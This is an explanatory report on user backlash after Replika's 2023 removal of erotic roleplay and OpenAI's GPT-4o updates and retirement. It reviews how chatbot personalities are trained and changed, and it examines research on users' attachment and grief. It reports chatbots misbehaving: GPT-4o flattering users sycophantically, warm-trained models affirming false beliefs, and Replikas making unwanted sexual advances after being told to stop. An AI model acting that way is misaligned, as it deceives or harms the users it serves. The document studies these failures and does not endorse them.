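# User backlash when chatbot personalities are changed: Replika in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2025

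## How a chatbot gets its personality and how its maker can change it

Three times between 2023 and 2025, the company behind Replika or ChatGPT changed how its chatbot talked, users objected, and the company undid at least part of the change. In February 2023 Luka, which makes Replika, stopped its artificial friends and partners from taking part in erotic roleplay (sexual text exchanges in character). A month later, Motherboard reported, anyone with an account from before 1 February could go back to the old version. In April 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, updated its GPT-4o model. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it within days, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Paying customers asked for the older model back, and the company restored it within 24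 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, users revolted again, partly over the newer model's colder personality, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported.

A chatbot's default personality is the tone and manner users get if they haven't changed any settings. The first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), a document on how its models should behave, lists tone, personality and response length as parts of a model's behaviour. Personality comes partly from training and partly from the service around the model, so a company can change one without changing the other.

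### What training puts into the model

A chatbot's personality starts with pretraining, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model is good at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of documents. *The persona selection model*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, argues that predicting dialogue and fiction well requires simulating the people in it. A pretrained model can therefore continue a script as many different characters. A chat product gives it a script with a user and an assistant, and the model fills in the assistant's lines. On this view, later training refines the assistant character without changing what kind of thing it is. Anthropic presents this as a theory, and is unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour it explains and whether it will still hold as companies do more of the later training.

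Pretraining a large model takes months, so companies do not rerun it to adjust a chatbot's tone. Users see changes from pretraining only when a company releases a new model, and the chatbot's vocabulary, humour, knowledge and answer length may then all change at once.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. OpenAI uses ideal responses written by people or existing models. Replika describes a much smaller effort in an undated blog post, *Creating a safe Replika experience*. Its staff put together several hundred sample answers on subjects such as racism, violence and abuse, trained the model on them, and judged that the result worked reasonably well in short contexts. Changing a model's voice does not take much data. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667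 pairs of messages and replies from real conversations, rewrote each reply to be warmer while keeping its content, and trained five models on the result. Most of the gain in warmth came in the first two passes through the data.

A user would notice such a change on every subject. A company needs weeks or months to prepare one. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024, about one every two to three months, and each involved new training of this later kind.

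The same updates include reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and the weights shift so that high-scoring kinds of response become more likely. The scores combine reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec, and whether users like it. How much each signal counts matters as much as which signals are included. User ratings are useful but risky, because people tend to reward agreement. Replika concedes in its post that its upvotes and downvotes can favour likability over accuracy, teaching the model to agree too much. OpenAI had added a signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the April 2025 update.

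Users get a little more praise or fewer objections, a tendency that might not stand out in any single reply. A company cannot simply subtract one reward signal from finished weights, so it has to train the model again or restore an earlier copy. OpenAI restored an earlier copy in April 2025, and the full rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable during the switch.

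### What the service adds around the model

The simplest way to change a chatbot's personality without altering its weights is to edit the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places ahead of every conversation and that users do not normally see. The developer Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of ChatGPT's system prompt from before and after OpenAI's first fix for the flattery. The older version included "Try to match the user's vibe". In the new one, OpenAI told the model to be warm yet honest and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI put the new wording in place late on a Sunday and began the slower rollback of the model the next day.

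According to a correction in Willison's post, OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording had not caused the trouble and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround. This is consistent with the RLHF Book's lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*, which ranks prompting as the easiest way to change how a model behaves, surprisingly effective but unstable, and training as the method that takes the most effort and has the most effect. After a prompt change, users get a chatbot with the same knowledge but different manners, and it may lapse into the old ones. Companies also use prompts for planned adjustments. OpenAI's release notes for 22 January 2026 describe making the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational through a system prompt update.

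Users can also change this layer, within limits. In explaining its approach to the Model Spec, OpenAI separates a small set of hard rules that no user can override from a larger set of defaults. For example, a user who asks for a mocking "roast" should generally get one, even though the default policy is against abuse.

A filter is a program, separate from the model, that sorts messages and blocks or redirects some of them. Replika's filter sorts every message from the user or the model into one of five classes: safe, unsafe, romantic, insult or self-harm. Replika also keeps scripted replies for when retraining would take too long, which it says it uses "to take immediate action". Users experience a filter as an abrupt refusal. Tong (2023) reported in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* that after the February change, Replika's chatbots answered sexual suggestions with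 "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." Filters also misclassify messages. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, confirmed to users that the company had introduced new filters, and The Decoder found users complaining that these were sometimes triggered by affectionate messages with nothing erotic in them. Because a filter is outside the model, a company can switch it on within hours and can in principle switch it off again for only some accounts.

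ChatGPT's memory feature lets context from earlier conversations influence the next response (Willison, 2025). This can affect the chatbot's manner as well as the facts it uses. OpenAI found that stored memories made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that they did so broadly. A company can quickly clear or disconnect stored memories, but can restore them only if it has kept a copy. Without them, the chatbot still sounds familiar but no longer remembers the user.

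After most updates, the chatbot's voice changes, but its name, picture and shared history can stay the same because stored memories are separate from the weights. Travis Butterworth, one of the Replika users Tong interviewed, said that his companion Lily Rose had become "a shell of her former self". Researchers use the term "identity discontinuity" for this sense that a chatbot is no longer the same one after an update.

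The last layer, routing, determines which model answers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) told customers that ChatGPT would now choose the right model for each task. The GPT-5 system card, a technical document published with the model, explains that a router picks between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needs and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller versions take over. The manner of the replies can therefore change from one message to the next without any retraining. In September 2025, users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering their emotional or sensitive messages, according to ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, a Chinese news report of October 2026 on the campaign to save GPT-4o. OpenAI described this as a safety mechanism.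 A company can change a routing rule on its servers at any time, and GPT-5's router also keeps changing because OpenAI trains it continuously on signals such as when users switch models.

### Why a user cannot keep the old version

All of these layers sit on the company's computers. When someone writes to ChatGPT or Replika, the message goes to a server, where the model produces the reply. Users can save the transcript, but they have no copy of the model, so if the company replaces it, they can't keep the old one by declining to update the app.

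Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, including the weights of several Llama, Mistral and Qwen models that Ibrahim and colleagues retrained. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can keep running the same model indefinitely, and its maker cannot take it back. The weights alone don't reproduce the full personality, however, because users would still have to supply the system prompt and memory themselves.

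OpenAI never released GPT-4o's weights. In a proposal published on 7 October 2026 and described by ITHome, one campaigner asks for only the finished weights, not the training data or methods. He compares this to keeping the cooked dish without demanding the recipe. OpenAI had not responded to the campaign's requests. As a partial substitute, developers could still reach GPT-4o after February 2026 through the API, a paid connection that lets other software send messages to a model. But critics quoted in the National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* said that the API version lacked the conversational depth of the one they had preferred in ChatGPT. OpenAI also hosts the API, and has scheduled the earliest GPT-4o version on it for removal on 23 October 2026.

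### Companion apps, assistants and two kinds of pleasantness

Replika is a companion app, a chatbot sold for friendship, romance or emotional support rather than for tasks. Tong reported that in 2023 users could pay $69.99 a year to designate their Replika as a romantic partner. ChatGPT is a general assistant, which people use for writing, coding, looking things up and many other purposes. Users do not always keep to the purpose a product is sold for. After the April 2025 episode, OpenAI acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier and had not treated as a primary focus. An update meant to improve office work also changes the model for people who confide in it.

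Such people often value warmth. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent, through signs of trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability. Suppose someone with a cold asks whether to take some leftover antibiotics. A chatbot could reply, "No. Colds are viral, and antibiotics do not act on viruses." A warmer reply with the same advice would be, "Sorry you're feeling so rotten! I'd leave the antibiotics, though, because colds are viral and antibiotics don't act on viruses."

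Sycophancy is telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. Ibrahim and colleagues test for it with questions such as "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." A sound reply would be "No, it is Paris," and a sycophantic one would be "Yes, it is London." The sycophantic reply is not warm, and a warm reply could still correct the user.

The two are separate by definition but hard to separate in training. Ibrahim and colleagues compared five models they had trained to be warmer with the originals on factual and medical questions. The warmer models were, on average, 7.4 percentage points more likely to give a wrong answer. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase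 sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, while a warm one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

Further training itself does not seem to be the cause, since three models that the team trained on curt, neutral rewrites of the same conversations did about as well as the originals or better. The researchers suggest that friendliness in human writing tends to go together with avoiding contradiction, so a model that learns one also learns the other. They acknowledge that their warm and cold examples may have differed in more than warmth. They also limit their claim to what happens by default, and leave open whether a developer could get both warmth and candour by training for them together. Koyejo, a researcher whom Fortune (2025) interviewed about the April update, described the aim as something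 like "a good friend who respectfully tells you when you're wrong".

Whether users want that friend depends partly on which kind of preference one considers. A stated preference is what people say they want, in a survey, a petition or a complaint. A revealed preference is what their behaviour suggests they want, judging by the replies they rate highly, the hours they spend or the subscription they keep paying for. A considered preference is what they would want after reflection and with good information. A thumbs-up records a revealed preference at the moment of reading, and OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first explanation of the April update, that it had focused too much on this sort of short-term feedback. Somebody has to infer a considered preference because no button records it, and a company and its users may well infer different things.

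## Replika removes erotic roleplay and restores it for some users, February to March 2023

### What Luka sold

In February 2023 it became clear that Luka and many of its customers disagreed about what Replika was for. Kuyda, Luka's founder and chief executive, traces the app to her friend Roman Mazurenko, who died after a car struck him in Moscow. She fed their text messages into a neural network to make a chatbot that wrote like him, and launched Replika about a year later, according to PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial*. At first, scripts supplied most of the emotional dialogue, but by early 2023 a language model generated 80 to 90 per cent of the conversation. Some users had been steering their chats towards romance since about 2018. Luka considered limiting this at the time, Kuyda said in remarks summarised in The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why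 people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings*. Users dissuaded the company by saying that romantic conversations helped with loneliness and sadness.

By March 2023 Luka counted two million users, 250,000 of whom paid. Romance was supposed to be for subscribers. *Why Replika chatbot stopped flirting with users* describes how they could choose whether their Replika was a friend, a mentor or a romantic partner. They could also make voice calls to it. Butterworth, whose companion was called Lily Rose, had designated the two of them as married.

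Luka also advertised Replika's sexual content. PC Gamer's writer saw Replika advertisements on social media in late 2022 that offered "NSFW pics" (not safe for work) and "hot roleplay". Other advertisements portrayed users as lonely and implied that they should pay for erotic roleplay or "spicy selfies", according to Vice's *'It's Hurting Like Hell'* (2023). Artem Rodichev, who worked at Replika for seven years and once ran its AI team, told Tong that the company emphasised sexual content after realising that it could raise subscriptions.

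Kuyda disputed this. "We never promised any adult content," she told Tong. She said customers had found their own way to unfiltered conversations, which Luka had not built the app for. She also said the company had briefly advertised NSFW pictures while experimenting with "hot selfies", but that she did not consider the pictures sexual because the avatars were not fully naked. A company representative told PC Gamer about a single advertisement, which had focused on romance and run for less than two weeks. PC Gamer's writer thought this understated how many advertisements there had been and how widely they had spread.

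Mazurenko's story makes it believable that Kuyda did not set out to build an erotic chatbot. Her claim that Luka never promised adult content is much harder to accept, given advertisements for "hot roleplay". Someone who subscribed after seeing one had good reason to think their subscription included erotic roleplay.

Not every user wanted erotic roleplay. In January 2023, Vice reported complaints that Replikas were making uninvited sexual advances, including to people on the free version. One man said his chatbot had tried to roleplay a rape scene after he told it to stop. A woman who said Replika had helped with her depression described violent sexual messages from her first chatbot. Others disliked the advertising because it made the app, and by extension its users, seem to be only about sex.

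### The Italian order

On 2 February 2023 the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, used an emergency power against Luka. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) gives the grounds. Journalists had tested Replika and reported replies that were unsuitable for children. The Garante then found that the app asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender but did not check their age, and that nothing blocked users who said they were minors. The main app stores rated Replika for people over 17, but Luka's terms of service banned only children under 13 and let older teenagers use it with a parent's permission. The Garante also thought that an app that affects people's moods could increase the risks to emotionally fragile users.

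The case fell under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to have a recognised legal basis for using personal data and to explain how they use it. Luka's privacy policy did not explain how the company used children's data, and Luka could not rely on a contract with them as its legal basis because Italian law does not let minors enter into contracts of this kind.

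The Garante ordered Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy immediately and asked it to report within 20 days on the steps it had taken. News reports tended to confuse the two deadlines. *Garante bans AI chatbot from processing Italians' personal data*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its annual global turnover. The maximum fine is correct, but the 20 days were for reporting back. The order applied only to Italy and did not require Luka to end erotic roleplay between its chatbots and adults.

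### What users met

The Garante publicised its order on 3 February, and reports of altered Replikas began soon afterwards. Luka gave no notice and published no patch notes. Users who tried to start a sexual scene got an evasive answer or were told "let's change the subject", and the "spicy selfies" stopped. On 3 February an account that appeared to be Kuyda's replied on Reddit to a complaint about the advertisements, saying that they were no longer running and that "the test was unfortunate". In the second week of the month she posted there again about "additional safety measures and filters", without saying what the filters blocked. Many users heard from the administrator of a Facebook group, who attributed the news to Luka, that erotic roleplay was "dead".

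In mid-February Luka adjusted the filters, and for a few days the rules were unclear. When Motherboard, Vice's technology section, tested its own Replika, the chatbot mostly deflected requests for sex on Tuesday but suggested a make-out session on Wednesday. On 17 February Kuyda defended the change in an interview with Vice, and the company maintained that it would not remove the filters.

Some users said that ordinary conversation had also become worse, and others said that their Replikas no longer seemed to remember who they were. PC Gamer's writer found the app relentlessly chipper, like a customer service agent barely holding together, but he had not used the earlier version and could not confirm a decline. Technical changes could explain the complaints. The company told him that it had fixed several bugs in the new filters and was also moving Replika to a new conversation model. Users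 could not tell whether a cold reply came from a filter, a bug or the new model.

Andrew McCarroll started using Replika, with his wife's blessing, while she was having physical and mental health problems. He told Tong that the company had in effect "lobotomized" his companion. "The person I knew is gone," he said. Butterworth, whose wife also knew about his chatbot, still sometimes saw traces of the old Lily Rose before the replies turned cold again. The isolation was the worst part for him, because he didn't know how to tell anyone around him what he was grieving for. On a forum he met a woman in California who was mourning her own Replika, and they began texting and roleplaying together.

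Moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide hotlines. Users demanded that Luka reverse the change, looked for a different app or tried to get around the filters. Some subscribers reported getting refunds. One-star reviews lowered Replika's Google Play rating to 3.3 in the PC Gamer writer's region. In an open letter, one user complained about both the change and Luka's silence: "We need to know you care and that you want us as customers."

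All of these accounts come from people who were upset enough to post or talk to a reporter. They show that some users felt real grief, but not how common it was among Replika's two million users. People who were relieved to be rid of unwanted advances had less reason to write.

### Whether the order caused the removal

Kuyda gave safety as the reason for the change. She told Vice that with unfiltered models, "it's just hard to make that experience safe for everyone." A month later she told Tong that she had felt the need to set safety and ethical standards proactively, and that Luka meant to allow nothing beyond "PG-13 romance". She said neither the Italian order nor investors had anything to do with the change. According to The Decoder, she also said Luka had been working on the filters long before the order.

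Others have doubted this, mostly because of the timing. A link seemed obvious to The Decoder, since other European authorities could have followed Italy's lead and the possible fines ran to tens of millions. *Why Replika chatbot stopped flirting with users* presents the change as following the Italian notice. *Replika AI Chatbot's Removal of Sexual Features Causes Emotional Harm to Users*, an entry in the OECD's AI incidents monitor, goes further and calls the change "partly prompted by regulatory concerns". The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated, so it adds little.

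Luka's letters to the Italian authority, the Garante, are better evidence. The Garante's later decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), summarises them. On 3 March 2023 Luka wrote that it had blocked access from Italy and started several projects to meet the Garante's requests, including one to improve moderation of inappropriate content. On 31 March it asked the Garante to lift the restriction. The measures it listed with specific reference to the order included limiting sexual conversations to users who were active on 1 February and making them unavailable to new users.

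This casts doubt on Kuyda's denial but does not refute it. The letter of 31 March describes the arrangement Luka had reached a week after restoring roleplay for earlier users, but it does not explain why Luka had taken roleplay away from them. Luka also had an obvious motive to present everything it had done as a response to the regulator, while Kuyda had a motive to tell customers and reporters that nobody had forced her to act. The order can't have obliged Luka to change Butterworth's chatbot in Denver, because Luka could comply by blocking access from Italy.

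The timing also doesn't show whether the order prompted the filters, because Luka could have put them in place within days or already had them ready to launch. The January complaints could have prompted both Luka's decision and the Garante's. They gave Luka a reason to act on safety regardless of Italy, and the Garante cited similar app-store reviews. Pressure from investors is another possible cause. Tong found that many venture capital firms avoid anything connected with pornography, but she had no evidence that they had pressed Luka, and two board members from such firms did not respond to her.

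Most likely, Luka already had reasons to restrict sexual content and the order made doing so more urgent. This is an inference from the dates and the letters. An internal plan dated before February would support Kuyda's account, but Luka has not published one.

### The restoration of 24 March

On 24 March, six days after Tong's report on Butterworth and McCarroll, Kuyda announced on Facebook that anyone who had signed up before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version. Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023) quotes her explanation. She wrote that the common thread in users' stories was that their Replika's personality had gone after the update, "and gone was your unique relationship". She said the only way to make up for that loss was to give people their partners back "exactly the way they were".

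Butterworth read the news on Reddit and switched the older version back on at around three the next morning. The sexual replies returned at once. "Oh, it feels wonderful to have her back," he said. But he had begun to worry that the developers would now forget Lily Rose and leave her an obsolete model.

Luka did not offer the choice to people who had joined after 1 February. Kuyda instead promised them a separate app for romantic relationships, which Luka would build with relationship experts and psychologists. Users' eligibility depended on when they had signed up, not on their age or vulnerability. OpenAI later made a related distinction when it kept GPT-4o available to paying users.

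Kuyda said that the sudden change had hurt people who already had a relationship with a chatbot. She did not say that she had been wrong about safety or that erotic roleplay belonged in Replika. New customers had no relationship to lose, so on this reasoning Luka could repair the harm and still keep its new default. Luka did keep it, and in May told the Garante that it had disabled sexually explicit content for new users and put romantic content behind a paywall.

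If unfiltered models were too hard to make safe, they were no safer for existing users, some of whom had just shown how much they depended on them. Luka in effect judged that removing the feature would harm existing users more than keeping it, but that offering it to new users would do more harm than withholding it. That could well be right, but Kuyda did not argue for it in her announcement.

On the Saturday, Kuyda said a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back. This is weak evidence of how many wanted to, since the option had been available for less than a day and some users would not have heard of it. The eligible group also included everyone with an account from before February, whether or not they had used Replika for erotic roleplay. The figure does suggest that the people who most wanted the old version were a small share of users, and Luka could satisfy them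 without changing anything for the rest.

Kuyda has since spoken more warmly about romance with chatbots. Tangermann reports in *Replika CEO* that when The Verge asked her about users who marry their chatbots, she said it was "alright as long as it's making you happier in the long run". Long-term happiness is closer to what a user would prefer on reflection than to what they ask for in the moment, and her remark leaves open who should judge whether a user is happier.

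### The Italian case since 2023

Users in Italy did not benefit from the restoration, because Luka had blocked the whole service there. In June 2023 Luka told the Garante that when Replika reopened in Italy it would have a free version and a paid version with romantic but no sexual content. Card payment would serve as an extra age check. On 22 June the Garante suspended its restriction, subject to several conditions, including an age check on every registration page and a waiting period to stop children the app had refused from entering another date of birth.

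The Garante continued its investigation and issued its decision on 10 April 2025. It found that on 2 February 2023 Luka had no age verification and had not identified a legal basis for each of its uses of personal data. The privacy policy was incomplete and available only in English. The Garante dropped an allegation about children's consent because Luka did not offer Replika to children. It also tested the newer age checks and found them easy to defeat. For example, users could avoid the waiting period by registering with a different email address in a private browser window. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to correct the remaining faults.

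In a press release on 19 May 2025, the Garante announced a €5 million fine against Luka and a new investigation into how the company trains the model behind Replika. The decision deals with data and children, but does not address the users' own complaint about what Luka owed the adults whose companions it had altered without warning.

The fine may not be final, because the Garante's notice of it still described an appeal as pending in May 2026. In a comparable case, a court in Rome annulled the Garante's €15 million fine against OpenAI on 18 March 2026, almost entirely on one procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). Luka had also raised a procedural objection, arguing that the Dutch authority should be in charge of the case because Luka's only EU establishment was in the Netherlands. The Garante rejected this because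 Luka had provided no evidence that the Dutch office existed.

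## What studies of Replika users found about attachment and loss

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School led the most thorough attempt to measure how the February change affected Replika's users. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reported two surveys of Replika users, an analysis of Reddit posts and two experiments. *Nature Human Behaviour* published an expanded version of this working paper in 2026. It draws on 54,861 Reddit posts, some about the launch of GPT-5, and seven surveys of 1,452 people, according to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026).

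### How close users felt to their Replikas

In the first study, the team posted a survey in four Reddit communities for Replika users and kept the answers of 101 people. Each person rated eight relationships: with a stranger, an acquaintance, a colleague, a close friend, a close family member, a brand, an app and their Replika. On a scale from 1 to 100, they rated how much they could count on each one when things went wrong and how satisfied they were with the relationship. They indicated how close they felt by choosing one of seven pictures of two circles, each showing more overlap than the last.

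On all three measures, participants put their Replika below close family and above everyone and everything else, including a close friend. The researchers write in their abstract that users feel closer to Replika than to "even their best human friend". This goes slightly further than the survey, which asked about a close friend rather than a best friend.

The ranking also depends on how participants felt about people. They felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, and the researchers suggest that they may have been more reclusive than average. A Replika could therefore rank above a friend partly because participants rated their friends low. Most participants paid for a monthly subscription, and the largest group, 37 per cent, regarded their Replika as a partner. People in romantic relationships with it reported more closeness than those who treated it as a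 friend. The researchers tried to correct for their unusual sample by matching its demographics to those of an earlier study. But people who join a Replika forum and answer an unpaid survey about it probably care more about the app than other users of the same age and sex.

The second study surveyed 120 Replika users about loss. Replika's chief executive helped the team post the survey on the company's official subreddit and Discord channel. Participants imagined that each of seven things had ceased to exist: their Replika, a pet, and their favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant and car. They then rated two statements, that they would mourn the loss and that life would have less meaning without it. Replika scored 64.0 out of 100 on average, lower than a pet (74.8) but higher than everything else, including a favourite brand (46.6).

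Because survey participants may say they would mourn something when they only mean they would be annoyed, the researchers first asked how disappointed and frustrated they would be. Replika scored 74.9 on this scale and a favourite app 75.4, which is no real difference. Participants still expected to mourn Replika much more, which is the survey's best evidence that they were not just describing a product they liked. The result also held after the researchers controlled for weekly hours spent with each thing, although those hours predicted mourning better than the kind of thing did.

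These answers are forecasts, and people can misjudge how they would feel. The list included no humans, so the survey can't show whether losing a Replika is like losing a friend. Participants' average age was 31 in the first study and 51 in the second, so neither group can represent Replika users in general.

Replika users were strongly attached to the chatbot before the February 2023 change and the press coverage of it. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) analysed 582 Reddit posts about mental health that Replika users wrote between 2017 and 2021. They found harms from emotional dependence on the chatbot, in patterns that resembled dependence on another person.

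### What changed on Reddit in February 2023

In their third study, De Freitas and colleagues looked at a real loss. They downloaded every archived post from January and February 2023 in subreddits with "replika" in their names. This gave them 12,793 posts by 3,784 users, which they divided at 3 February. They then used software to classify each post as positive, negative or neutral and to identify its main emotion.

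The number of posts rose from 93 a day to 374. Users wrote about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before the change, and 60 positive and 141 negative ones afterwards. Posts containing phrases connected with mental health, such as "I feel alone" and "I want to die", rose from 4 (0.13 per cent) before the change to 63 (0.65 per cent) after it. Posts with the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321.

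The number of posts quadrupled, which would raise almost any count, so shares are a better measure. The average daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. The researchers also checked whether this happens every winter or after every Replika update. The negative share fell by one point in the same weeks of 2022, and by four points after another update, Ask Replika, in June 2023.

These comparisons make a seasonal pattern or general grumbling about updates unlikely explanations. But they can't separate the effect of losing erotic roleplay from that of other events that month. Luka was also changing the conversation model, and users were reading one another's posts and news of the Italian order. Different people may also have been posting before and after the change. If contented users stopped posting and angry users who had rarely posted began posting more, the negative share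 would rise without anyone's mood changing. The researchers acknowledge that the study can't establish causation.

Still, the change very likely set off most of the reaction, since many users wrote about it explicitly. The size of the reaction is less certain. In the published version, the share of negative posts rises from 13 per cent to 38 per cent, according to Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026), and Infobae reports that it stayed high on 29 of the next 30 days. The working paper's daily averages show a rise from about 25 per cent to about 38 per cent, so the increase is nearly twice as large in the published version. The two versions cover slightly different dates, but the difference more likely arose because the team switched to a large language model, which classified fewer of the January posts as negative.

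Classifiers also get individual posts wrong. The earlier software labelled more posts joyful after the change, which surprised the researchers until they read some of them. Many were jokes, ironic remarks, tips for getting round the filters or fond memories of the old Replika, and the software had mislabelled a few others. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled sad. They judged that 65 expressed sadness explicitly, 60 connected it with changes in the user's Replika, and 40 with losing the Replika altogether.

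The software counted about 43 sad posts a day after the change. If 40 per cent of them were about a lost Replika, that makes about 17 a day, or roughly one in twenty of all posts. This rough estimate leaves out people who expressed grief as anger, but it suggests that mourning in the strict sense was a small part of what users wrote. Most users wrote nothing. The 3,784 people in the sample equal about one in 500 of the two million users Luka claimed that March.

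### Grief, refunds and mental health

De Freitas told Infobae he was struck by users who spoke as if they were grieving rather than like customers with a complaint. In his team's data, however, five times as many posts after the change mentioned a refund as used one of the mental health phrases. Both counts are incomplete, since people can grieve without using a phrase on the list and complain without asking for a refund. Many users probably both grieved and complained.

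The researchers concluded that the change substantially affected users' mental health. They also read 100 posts about serious problems such as depression, and in 32 of them users blamed changes in their Replika. The phrase search had flagged only 67 posts, so these 100 cannot all have come from it, and the 32 do not show how common such problems were. In the published version, about 20 per cent of the Replika posts that expressed a loss of attachment also mentioned mental health, with words like "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that this measure counts words and is not a clinical assessment.

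He also said that heavy users are more likely to post on Reddit and may differ from other people in ways that explain some of the effect, such as having fewer friends offline. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a 2026 systematic review, adds that the available evidence does not establish that emotional dependence on a companion chatbot is a clinical disorder.

Even a small share can matter when some of the phrases are about wanting to die. But nobody measured the same users' mental health before and after February 2023, so it is unknown how many of them became ill because of the change.

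Users of other companies' chatbots have reacted in similar ways. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or closed a chatbot that people used for companionship. The study tracked language in Reddit communities devoted to each platform and used other communities as controls, to distinguish reactions to the chatbot from changes in mood across Reddit. Immediately after the disruptions, users expressed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feeling. On several measures, the reaction was stronger where the company had removed more of what sustained the relationship.

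Thirty cases with controls are better evidence of cause and effect than the February 2023 change to Replika alone. But unless users had lost access completely, Do and colleagues included a case only if there was already evidence that users had reacted badly. They chose this rule to exclude routine updates, so their average is good evidence of how people react to an update that has gone wrong, but weak evidence of how they react to a typical one.

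### Why a changed chatbot can seem like a lost one

Replika's users still had the app, and their companions had the same names and faces, yet many users said their companion was gone. To explain this, De Freitas and colleagues drew on research on personal identity. That research goes back partly to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who used thought experiments to ask what has to continue for someone to remain the same person. Psychologists have since asked ordinary people which changes would make them say that somebody was no longer the same person.

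In five experiments, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) found that when people judged whether someone was still the same person, moral character and personality mattered more to them than most memories or desires. People who had a relative with a neurodegenerative disease tended to judge the same way. A father who forgets names but is still kind may seem more like himself than one who remembers everything but has become cruel.

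After Replika's 2023 change, companions that had returned users' affection for years began to deflect it. If people judge chatbots as they judge each other, this should disturb them more than a new face would. In a supplementary experiment, companion-app users did regard a loss of erotic roleplay or a turn to coldness as a bigger break in the companion's identity than a loss of facial expressions.

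Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, warns that the order in which people rank human traits can't simply be carried over to AI, and thinks it safer to borrow only the general principle that some traits matter more than others. Ru also suggests that users remember what a chatbot is like with them in particular, as well as what it is like in general. Nobody has yet tested this theory over a long relationship, but it would explain why a standard polite reply could seem so wrong to someone who had spent years building private jokes and routines with a Replika.

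Some users may have felt that the company was interrupting their companion, not that the companion itself had changed. In *We Share an Unbreakable Bond*, Rocha (2025) studied how members of a Replika subreddit decided when their chatbots seemed real. Members associated realness with slang, typing mistakes, humour and feeling. Scripted replies were formal and sometimes sounded like legal notices, so members thought they sounded like a corporation. They taught each other how to recognise scripts and avoid triggering them. A user who attributed the refusals to Luka could still believe that the old companion was there, and would have good reason to demand it back.

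### Experiments with a colder chatbot and a way back

Because the Reddit data could not establish causation, the team ran an experiment. The 320 participants in the fourth study used a companion app, though not necessarily Replika, and imagined that its maker had updated it that day. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that their companion thought and acted as before. They told the other group that it had lost interest in deep interactions, rejected their attempts to spend time together and was cold to them. Some people in each group also read that they could return to the companion's pre-update version.

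Participants whose companion had turned cold scored 50.6 out of 100 for mourning if they could not return to the old version, and 39.0 if they could. Among participants whose companion had not changed, the scores were 8.5 without that option and 16.2 with it. The researchers suspect that the option worried this last group by making them wonder why the company would keep the old version if the update had really changed nothing.

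The researchers assigned the scenarios at random, so the differences in these answers come from what people read. An option to revert reduced the mourning, but most of it remained. People who had the option still scored 70 out of 100 on the questions about identity discontinuity when their companion turned cold, compared with 23 when it had not changed. The researchers conclude that it is better for companies to avoid such changes than to rely on an option to undo them. Do and colleagues found a similar pattern in real disruptions, where users reacted worse on several measures when the company had done less to help them through the change. Such help included letting users export their data or keep access to the old version.

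It is less clear how the option helps. Before the experiment, the researchers filed a plan predicting that people would first conclude that their companion was no longer the same, and that the option would then soften their grief. The results better fitted another explanation, that people with the option were less likely to see the companion as lost in the first place. The researchers acknowledge departing from their plan, but because they chose this explanation after seeing the results, it needs a new test, particularly since participants answered the questions about identity and mourning together on one page. It is impossible to tell from their answers which feeling came first.

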